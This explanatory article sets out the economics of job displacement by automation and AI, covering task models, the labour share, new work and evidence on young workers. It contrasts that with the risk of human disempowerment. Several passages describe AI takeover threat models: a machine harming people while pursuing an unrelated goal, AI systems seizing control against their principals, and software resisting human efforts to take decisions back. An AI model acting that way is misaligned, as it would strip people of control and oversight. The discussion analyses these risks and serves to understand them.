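# Automation of labour: job displacement and the risk that machines take humanity's place

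## What is the difference between machines taking jobs and machines taking humanity's place?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. For as long as it has existed, workers have feared that it would take their jobs or hold down their wages. A different fear, almost as old, is that machines will come to decide what happens in the world, and that humanity will lose control of its future or die out. People express both fears by saying that machines will "replace us", and they do not always notice which one they mean.

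Senator Richard Blumenthal confused job losses with the threat to humanity's existence on 16 May 2023, while chairing a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. The witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Blumenthal had already called the displacement of millions of workers perhaps the biggest nightmare of the new technology. He then quoted Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him adding that Altman might have been thinking of employment, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare in the long term".

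Altman had meant human extinction. The sentence opens *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post in which he explains how such a machine could kill everyone without being evil. In pursuing some unrelated goal, it might need resources that people were using and wipe them out along the way, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing the bacteria ill. The post does not mention employment. Shin (2023), a Fortune article listing Altman's worries three weeks after the hearing, included an interview in which he described the worst case as "lights out" for humanity.

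At the hearing, though, Altman answered the question about jobs. He expected a significant effect that nobody could predict in detail. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, was good at tasks but not at whole jobs, and that it would eliminate some jobs entirely but better ones would appear. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was less sure that new work would always turn up. He also said that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Blumenthal invited a reply, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He added that this could happen in many ways and that he wanted to work with the government to prevent it, but he did not mention extinction in his reply. The Japan Times (2023) noted in a comment piece that the senator's great fear was for jobs, while Altman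 believed that jobs would get better and that superintelligent machines threatened humanity's existence.

Twitter users mocked Blumenthal's remark. Two years later, the blogger jesswhittles returned to it in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, which dates it to July 2023. The official print, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), confirms the May date. The subcommittee's July hearing, which Senator Josh Hawley's office (2023) described in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, had other witnesses. jesswhittles thought the mockery was fair, but wondered whether the two dangers were really so far apart. If AI replaced almost all human work, people might become so powerless that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. Later sections consider whether that follows, a question that requires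 separate names for the two dangers.

### Terms

A task is a single type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks, so software can take over several of a lawyer's tasks without eliminating her job. Job displacement happens when workers lose jobs or earnings because machines have taken over their tasks. It includes both a typist who soon finds another job at lower pay and one who never works again.

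The unemployment rate measures only part of this, because it counts only people who are looking for work. In a town of 100 adults where 60 have jobs and 5 are looking, the unemployment rate is 5 out of 65, a little under 8 per cent. If those five give up looking, the rate drops to zero, though nobody has found a job. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 65 to 60 per cent. Economists also track the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and land.

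Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do all, or nearly all, the work people do. Definitions vary, and the differences affect forecasts. People might still be hired once AGI existed because of what economists call comparative advantage, which is the ability to produce something while giving up less of other goods than another producer would, even if that producer is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because every hour she spent typing would be an hour not spent on surgery. For AI, the scarce hours would be hours of compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems.

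Human disempowerment means that people collectively can no longer steer the economy, governments or their own future. It could happen through gradual disempowerment, as AI replaces people in work, government and culture, or through an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people they were supposed to serve. Altman's blog post describes a takeover that ends in extinction.

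An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Disempowerment can qualify even if everybody survives, as long as it is permanent and the loss is drastic enough. Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean how well an AI system or institution does what people want.

These terms have not replaced the older vocabulary in politics. When Altman appeared before the Senate again in May 2025, the blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, heard almost nothing about catastrophic risks and nothing about existential ones. He complained that neither senators nor witnesses acknowledged any such worry beyond "the effect on jobs".

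### The two worries compared

| | Job displacement | Human disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Workers whose tasks machines take over; employers and customers often gain | People in general, in the end perhaps including the owners of the machines |
| What they lose | Income, and often standing and routine | The power to decide, and with it any secure claim to income |
| Whether they can recover it | Often, through new work or public support | Perhaps never |
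| What drives it | Machines that do the work more cheaply | Decisions passing to AI, because people hand them over or AI systems seize them |
| What would reveal it | Unemployment, participation, wages, the labour share | No standard measure exists |

The two differ most in how easily people can recover from them. A worker who loses her job may find another, and if she does not, voters can decide to tax the owners of the machines and support her. This may happen slowly and badly, and some people never earn as much again, but the remedy exists as long as governments answer to people. Human disempowerment would remove that remedy, because people would no longer control the institutions they would need to reverse it. Control can be lost by degrees. A ministry that lets software decide who receives a benefit can usually take the decision back. That becomes harder once the officials who knew how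 to do the work have left, and harder still if the software can resist.

Alignment also affects the two risks differently. A perfectly obedient AI system can still put people out of work. Progress on alignment could even speed up displacement, because employers have more reason to buy a system that reliably follows instructions. Misalignment is, by contrast, the main concern in an AI takeover, because a system that does what people want does not take control against their wishes.

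jesswhittles reports that *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, proposes tracking AI's share of gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces. The figure would be worth knowing, but it is a rough guide to who is in charge. Human owners might keep firm control of machines that produced nine tenths of a country's output, and an AI system that ran the country's air defences would hardly add to the figure.

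### Fewer jobs, a smaller share, or a loss of control

"Replacement" can mean that machines take jobs, take workers' share of income, or take humanity's place. The first two can happen separately. Suppose a country has an income of £10 billion, of which workers receive £6 billion. If new machines raise the total to £15 billion while employment and wages stay the same, the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent. If instead half the workers lose their jobs, the other half see their pay double, and total income stays at £10 billion, the labour share remains 60 per cent.

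Neither figure shows whether people are still in control. In a rich country where machines do all the work, the state could tax their owners to give every citizen a comfortable income. No one would have a job and the labour share would be zero. But the citizens could still elect a parliament, the parliament could change the tax or close a data centre, and both officials and machines would carry out its decisions. Pensioners already live somewhat like this, since they no longer work but politicians still court their votes. It is reasonable to doubt that a whole country could go on this way. jesswhittles points out that universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, is meant to get money to people without jobs, which is a different problem from how they keep any power.

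A country could have a job for every adult and a steady labour share while AI systems decide which firms get credit, what the laws contain and whom the police arrest, with no human office able to overrule them. A labour economist would find nothing wrong in the statistics. Full employment does not prove that people hold power. Serfs, for example, worked all their lives and had almost no say in how their country was run.

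### Early history

The economist David Ricardo had long believed that machinery benefited every class. He reasoned that if a new machine made stocking-makers redundant, the owner of the capital that had paid them would use it to employ them at something else. He changed his mind in 1821, in a new chapter on machinery in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He concluded there that replacing labour with machines is often very harmful to workers, and that their fear of it was not mere prejudice.

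He argues from a worked example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. In a year his workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, enough to replace the wages and leave him £2,000 profit. The next year he sets half of them to building a machine. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left for wages, less than half the previous £13,000. From then on, the business needs to produce only £7,500 a year, after repairs to the machine, to maintain his profit, so he has no reason to regret the change. On these numbers, workers lose jobs and their share of output falls from about 87 to 73 per cent.

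Ricardo did not want governments to hold machinery back. He argued that inventions arrive gradually and that cheaper goods let capitalists save more and so hire again. If a country discouraged machines, capital would go abroad and the demand for labour at home would vanish. He also described how workers could be displaced without machines. A farmer who employs a hundred men may find that the food for fifty of them would yield more if he fed it to horses. He profits from the swap, but the men are worse off unless his income grows enough to employ them as well as keep the horses.

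John Maynard Keynes was more optimistic, although he wrote during the Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he popularised the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that a fifteen-hour week might be enough to satisfy most people's need to work. The lasting problem would be how to use the free time. In *Labor's Paradise Lost*, an essay for Project Syndicate, Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky pointed out that the forecast did not account for later developments: working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that.

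Ricardo and Keynes disagreed about how workers would fare, but neither considered that people might stop running things. Keynes named four conditions, all matters of human choice, that would determine how soon abundance came: control of population, the avoidance of war, a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate of saving.

In June 1863, Samuel Butler suggested that machines would take humanity's place. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared under the name Cellarius in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving far faster than plants or animals, and argued that people were building their own successors as rulers of the earth. He predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", well fed and kindly treated but no longer in charge.

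In Butler's scenario, which is partly comic (he imagines the courtship of steam engines), people lose control to machines while employment rises. Hardly anyone is out of work, because the machines need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, and Butler saw more men every day giving their whole working lives to tending them. He also anticipated that this loss of control might be hard to reverse. He called for the destruction of every machine, then added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

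Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, discussed both job loss and machine takeover in a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He expected fierce opposition to thinking machines from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. He was much less reassuring about control. He thought the machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take over at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, he said that people might keep such machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments, but that humanity would still feel "greatly humbled".

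The Czech writer Karel Čapek had by then combined the two worries in one plot. His 1920 play, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are manufactured workers made of something like flesh, and their maker sells them by the thousand. The general manager tells a visitor that the best worker is the cheapest one, so the engineer left out everything in a human being that does not contribute directly to work. Town councils buy robots to sweep the streets, and later buyers use them as soldiers. After one of the company's scientists secretly makes a few hundred robots more human, they lead a world revolt, which succeeds easily because robots far outnumber people and have long experience of bearing arms. They kill everyone except Alquist, the company's builder, whom they spare because he is a worker. Killing the others is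 a mistake, because the robots' bodies wear out after about twenty years, the formula for making new ones is lost, and Alquist does not know it.

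## Why has automation not ended human work so far?

Machines now do nearly all the spinning, reaping and telephone switching that people once did, but most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs. The MIT researchers Autor and Thompson note in *Beyond Job Displacement* that roughly 60 per cent of the value industrialised economies produce still goes to labour.

Economists have long disputed the fear that work will run out. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss attacked what he called the "Lump of Labour" theory, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever one worker does leaves less for the rest. The usual reply is that cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, which somebody also has to make. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, think this reply is weaker than it looks. Demand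 for labour grows in step with productivity only if labour's share of income holds steady, and nothing in the reply guarantees that it will, since customers might spend what they save on things that machines make.

### The task model

Economists divide production into tasks to work out when workers gain or lose from automation. Joseph Zeira set out the formal model in 1998. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described occupations by the tasks they contain, and from 2018 Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added new tasks to the model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to compare possible paths for the economy up to 2030.

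In the model, either labour or capital can do a given task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker earns £10 an hour and picks 50 kilograms of apples an hour, at a cost of 20p a kilogram. A picking machine rents for £50 an hour and picks 200 kilograms, at 25p a kilogram. The machine is four times as fast, but the farmer keeps the worker. If wages rise to £15, the worker costs 30p a kilogram and the farmer switches to the machine, although it has not improved. In general, a machine takes over a task when its advantage in speed is greater than the ratio of its rent to the worker's wage. In this example, the machine's advantage is four, and the wage rise lowers the ratio from five to about three and a third.

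Suppose an economy's spending is split equally among 100 tasks. People do 60 of them, so the labour share is 60 per cent, and if output is worth £100 billion, workers earn £60 billion. Machines then take over six of the 60. This displacement effect cuts the labour share to 54 per cent and, at the same output, total pay to £54 billion.

But firms switched to machines because they were cheaper. Prices therefore fall, people can afford more, and demand rises for every task, including the 54 that workers still do. This is the productivity effect. At a 54 per cent share, total pay returns to £60 billion only if output rises by 11.1 per cent, to £111.1 billion. If output grows by only 5 per cent, workers as a group earn £56.7 billion, less than before. If it grows by 20 per cent, they earn £64.8 billion, more than before despite their smaller share. Even then, the people who did the six lost tasks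 may get none of the gain.

The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves, but displacement does not. A machine that does £100 worth of work for £99 takes the whole £100 away from workers and makes the economy only £1 richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Korinek and colleagues show that the supply of machines also matters. If firms can get as many as they want without raising the rent, capital owners earn no more per machine than before, and the whole gain goes to average wages. If machines are scarce, rents rise, and when the saving is small enough, wages fall below what they would have been without the new technology.

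The last part of the model is the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear that people do more cheaply than machines. Suppose three such tasks replace three old ones that machines used to do. Workers now have 57 of the 100 tasks, and output needs to rise by only 5.3 per cent to keep their total pay from falling. With six new tasks, the labour share returns to 60 per cent and workers share fully in any growth.

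### Tasks that need one another

The example assumes that every task keeps its 1 per cent of spending however cheap it becomes. Many tasks do not keep a fixed share, because one is useless without the other. Suppose each contract takes an hour of drafting and an hour of negotiation, at £50 for each. Software then cuts the cost of drafting to £10. The price of a contract falls from £100 to £60, and negotiation's share of it rises from half to 83 per cent. Cheaper contracts also attract more clients, all of whom need a negotiator. Korinek and colleagues use the term "weak link" for the tasks that people still do, and the share of spending that goes to these tasks grows because nobody can do without them.

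Negotiators gain from this, but there may still be less work overall. If 100 clients used to pay for 200 hours of human work, the firm now needs 200 clients for the same 200 hours, and a 40 per cent price cut may not attract that many.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers shift towards whatever has become cheaper. When it is below one, spending moves towards the tasks that stay expensive, as in the contract example. When it is above one, spending moves towards the cheap, automated tasks, and the people who do the remaining tasks receive a smaller share. Korinek and colleagues assume a value of 0.5, but some published estimates are below one and others are above it. It is therefore plausible that the weak link protects workers in many trades, but this is unproven for the economy as a whole.

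### New kinds of work

A task model that includes only displacement and productivity effects predicts that the labour share will mostly fall and that workers will crowd into an ever smaller range of activities, because firms seldom hand a task back to people once a machine does it. Autor and colleagues observe that the share has instead risen and fallen from decade to decade, while the variety of work has grown. They think the model also needs to account for the creation of new work.

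The best evidence comes from the index of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify what people write on their forms. When coders keep meeting a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The bureau added "airplane designer" in the 1950 edition, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions and estimated that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 per cent for professionals and 46 per cent for production workers.

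That estimate is probably too high. The bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that employment was proportional to the number of titles. If ten of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work. For the 2026 paper, the same team gained access to what individual workers had written on their survey forms between 2011 and 2023. They found 18.3 per cent in jobs added to the index since 1970, which is still a large share but well below the third or so that the older method would have given. Their matching rules were cautious, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

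Automation itself does not seem to create the jobs that replace the ones it destroys. In their 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as augmentation, meaning an invention that makes workers' output better or more varied, if it resembled what an occupation produces. For example, they linked a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails to nail technicians. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers carry out, as a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing did. New job titles appeared where there was a lot of augmentation, but automation did not predict them.

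Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so the team repeated the analysis using only patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. They again found that augmentation created new work and raised employment, while automation cut employment and created no new work. Demand also matters, since competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new job titles in the occupations it hit.

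The balance that has kept people employed depends on inventions that automate work and inventions that augment workers, and these findings include no mechanism that forces augmentation to keep up with automation. The paper has some evidence that augmentation has been falling behind. Automation has eroded demand for workers more since 1980 than in the four decades before, while the boost from augmentation has not grown, although the researchers warn that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion.

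New work has also gone to different people from those who lost the old. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions, with a second cluster in low-paid services for people without degrees. Autor and Thompson remark that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers. Factories put Britain's handloom weavers out of work fairly quickly after 1815, but working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. Modern technologies also spread slowly. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo traced 6,259 of them through patents and job advertisements and found that a technology's presence in the labour market peaks 35 years after its introduction.

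### The labour share over the long run

Nicholas Kaldor documented in 1961 that labour's share of income had been very stable, and it stayed roughly so for much of the twentieth century. Since the early 2000s it has fallen substantially in many industrialised countries. Autor and colleagues put the drop in the United States, where it was steepest, at about six percentage points, or a tenth of the share. After a fall of that size, the same as in the worked example, output must grow by about 11 per cent to keep workers' total pay level. American output grew by far more than that over those two decades, so total pay still rose.

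Economists disagree about why labour's share of income has fallen. Autor and colleagues think the task model explains the fall better than older models, in which machines replace labour too gradually to easily account for such a large drop. When a machine can do a task outright, people can lose that task very quickly. As the American telephone company AT&T introduced mechanical switching between 1920 and 1940, cities that made the change lost 50 to 80 per cent of their local operators within a decade. Many studies of firms and industries also link new technology to a lower labour share, though there are prominent counterexamples.

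Other economists put more weight on different causes of the fall in labour's share of income. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin pointed in 2013 to companies moving labour-intensive production abroad. They also found that part of the measured fall came from how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between labour and capital. Simcha Barkai argued in 2020 that the share going to pay for capital had fallen too, and that the share going to profits had risen to make up the difference. Economists have not settled how much of the fall each cause explains, but if these causes account for most of it, the fall is weak evidence that new tasks have stopped keeping pace with automation.

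### Expert and inexpert tasks

Even when an occupation survives automation, its pay can go either way. In 1980 accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their day on routine work that computers would later take over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give estimates of what happened to them, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
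|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The effects differed because computers took over the easier tasks in one job and the harder tasks in the other. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping, the easier part of their job, and kept the problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the pricing and record-keeping that had required training, leaving counting and stacking. Almost anyone could now do the job, so more people took it and the pay fell.

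Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of the descriptions, on the theory that describing skilled tasks takes words that are rare in everyday English and specific to a field. When the expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 per cent, and its employment tended to fall relative to other occupations. Separately, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both workers and pay.

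The vocabulary measure works badly for managers, whose job descriptions score as unskilled because they are full of phrases like "prepare plans". Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason, since companies need only so much accounting and hire fewer clerks when each one gets more done. But demand alone does not easily explain why the number of inventory clerks grew while their pay fell.

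Counting the tasks a machine can do in an occupation is therefore a poor way to predict wages, because the same task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Proofreading is a side task for a professor but a core skill for an editorial assistant, so software that does it well gives the professor more time for other work and makes the assistant's expertise less valuable. The effect can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson think this may happen in Amazon's warehouses, where software first removed most of the thinking from the job and robots may now remove the lifting, leaving fewer but more technical and better-paid positions.

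Expertise also helps explain why new work pays well at first. Autor and colleagues found that people in jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned nearly 5 per cent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county whose jobs existed by 1970. People in jobs introduced in the 1970s no longer earned a premium. The most likely explanation is that few people have the necessary skills when a job is new, and others then learn them, though the newest jobs may just be better jobs.

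### What would have to stay true

New tasks could help workers only because machines were not cheaper at all of them. A new task, like an old one, goes to whoever or whatever can do it for less money, and so far that has often been a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) describe how mechanisation took over much of people's physical labour and computers took over much of their standardised data processing, but each left large areas of work that only humans could do.

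Automation has not ended human work partly because programmers had to spell out every step for a computer. People can recognise a friend in a baby photograph or make a persuasive argument without being able to explain how, so programmers could not write rules for these tasks. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". Modern AI learns from examples instead of written rules, and Autor and Thompson judge that it has arguably overcome the paradox.

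They still expect new kinds of expertise to emerge, and call the opposite view the "lump of expertise fallacy". They are unsure whether the new work will come fast enough and whether displaced workers will be able to do it. But even an endless supply of new tasks helps workers only if people can do them more cheaply than machines. Some partnerships between people and machines have also been short. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat either one alone until computers improved so much that human help was no longer useful.

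The census record cannot show how secure people's advantage is, because a task enters the index only after enough people do it for a living. A new task that went straight to machines would never appear. Autor and colleagues think it quite plausible that automation creates such tasks, but they could not measure them. The long list of new job titles shows that people got some of the new tasks, but not what share they got or whether that share is shrinking.

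Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz set out the case that AI will differ from past automation in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, slides for a Washington conference in February 2018. They contrasted "techno-pessimists", who expect relatively little of the technology, with "techno-optimists", who expect a great deal. The pessimists see AI as the latest wave of automation, painful in the short run but followed by new jobs. The optimists expect it to replace people in thinking, the "last bastion" of their comparative advantage over machines. Korinek and Stiglitz added that this was clearly some way off, but that human labour will be redundant once AGI exists.

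In the task model, this argument requires machines to be cheap as well as capable. The farmer in the earlier example kept his apple picker even though the machine was four times as fast. If machines are cheap enough to take each new task as it appears, reinstatement stops and growth alone has to make up the whole loss. In the 100-task economy, workers who kept only six tasks would need output to grow tenfold for their total pay to stay the same, and if they kept none, no amount of growth would be enough.

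## How much work has AI displaced up to now?

An AI system that can do someone's job displaces her only when an employer uses it in her place, so tests of what AI can do don't measure how many people have lost work to it. In one test of freelance projects, the share that AI completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months. Meanwhile, American employers kept adding jobs, including 165,000 in October 2026, according to PBS News in *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). The clearest sign of displacement is among people in their early twenties, but economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

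### What AI can do

The freelance test, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them obtained through the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, video games, data analysis and sound editing. Each consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

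An AI agent, a system that can carry out many steps on its own, receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and each judges whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote, with no partial credit for near misses.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of 240 projects, or 6. The evaluators judged nearly half of the agents' products to be of poor quality and found parts missing from more than a third. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed 41.3 per cent, or about 99 projects. That was about twice the rate of Anthropic's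 earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The automation rate counts all projects equally, whether a $50 logo or a $10,000 building design. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so they were mostly on cheaper projects. If newer systems also succeed mostly on cheaper projects, 41 per cent of the projects would account for much less than 41 per cent of the pay.

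The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They dropped work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Every project comes with a written brief, whereas many employees spend part of their week working out what needs doing.

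Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, describes a similar limit in salaried work. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of about 35 did then. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of his earlier job as a junior staffer there, which was mostly analysis and drafting, but not the chairman's job of briefing the president and testifying to Congress. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, have much the same training, but they run meetings and build coalitions, and Furman thinks most of them are safer than some senior economists at his old council. A measure that gives everyone with the same job title the same rating would not capture this difference.

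### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence that employers have begun to need fewer people comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms with unbroken records from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, an estimate of how far language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could take over their tasks. Software developers are among the most exposed workers and cleaners among the least.

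Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the rest. About half of that gap is lost jobs, and the other half is growth that the exposed occupations missed. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

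On the measure that the researchers now prefer, the gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 per cent, but that figure is not directly comparable because it came from a more complex statistical model, which adjusted for whatever was happening to each firm as a whole.

Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. Layoffs cannot explain the gap, because young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large as in other occupations. This displacement is hard to see because graduates who were never hired don't appear in lists of redundancies. Base pay has barely changed, although the payroll data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed jobs.

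Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation. They drew on Anthropic's index of conversations with its Claude models, which separates handing a task over to the AI from getting help with it. Employers had cut back on young workers in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure, roughly the typical difference between occupations, had about 10 per cent fewer young workers. There was no such fall where people mostly got help, and employment of workers in their forties rose slightly. This pattern is what one would expect if AI were the cause, and it fits the earlier evidence from patents that automation cuts employment while augmentation raises it.

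### Rival causes in the American data

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were about to cut back after a burst of pandemic hiring. Either could have hurt the same young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without technology firms and then without computer occupations, and the gap hardly changed. They also compared occupations that were alike in other respects:

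| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed fifth of occupations against least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Working from home | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. Builders depend on cheap borrowing far more than office workers do, yet AI can do little of builders' work, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rises affected office work.

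Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Schools closed during the pandemic, and recent graduates may be less well prepared than earlier ones. Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the margin of error runs from 19 points lower to 3 points higher. But AI may most reduce the value of knowledge that people learn from books. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. They treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range, which seems fair, though neither is an estimate of what AI caused.

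Researchers still dispute how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Managers may be less willing to hire beginners whom they cannot train in person. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could, the link remained. The results most likely differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

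A general fall in hiring could also be mistaken for an effect of AI. American firms have been hiring and losing fewer people since 2022. This may barely affect older workers who already have jobs, but new graduates need to be hired, and jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree. However, the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although this age group is small.

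The timing gives some support to each side. Exposed occupations boomed relative to others early in the pandemic, and their decline began in 2020, well before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen about 30 percentage points from its peak, relative to the least exposed fifth. About 13 of those points just reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took the exposed occupations below their 2018 and 2019 level, which a return to normal would not have done.

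The gap may also be unusually large among ADP's clients, which are bigger than the average firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, they fell only about 2 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree on education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. It is reasonable to believe that young people have lost ground in exposed office jobs, but not that the 19 per cent figure applies to the whole country.

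### Danish firms with and without AI

If AI is causing the decline, firms that use it should have cut back on young workers more than firms that do not. Danish records make it possible to check this. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering eleven exposed occupations that included accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024.

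The researchers used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how two groups changed over time rather than how they differ at one moment. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. After November 2022 the earnings of users and non-users moved together. The data rule out an average effect on pay or hours of more than 2 per cent.

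Danish employers also have fewer early-career workers in several exposed occupations than they did in 2022. But the decline was no larger at the workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, about 43 per cent of the total, than at the rest. Even if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had the largest fall consistent with the data, a third of a percentage point, chatbots would account for 0.14 points of a drop of about 0.6 points in young workers' share of employment.

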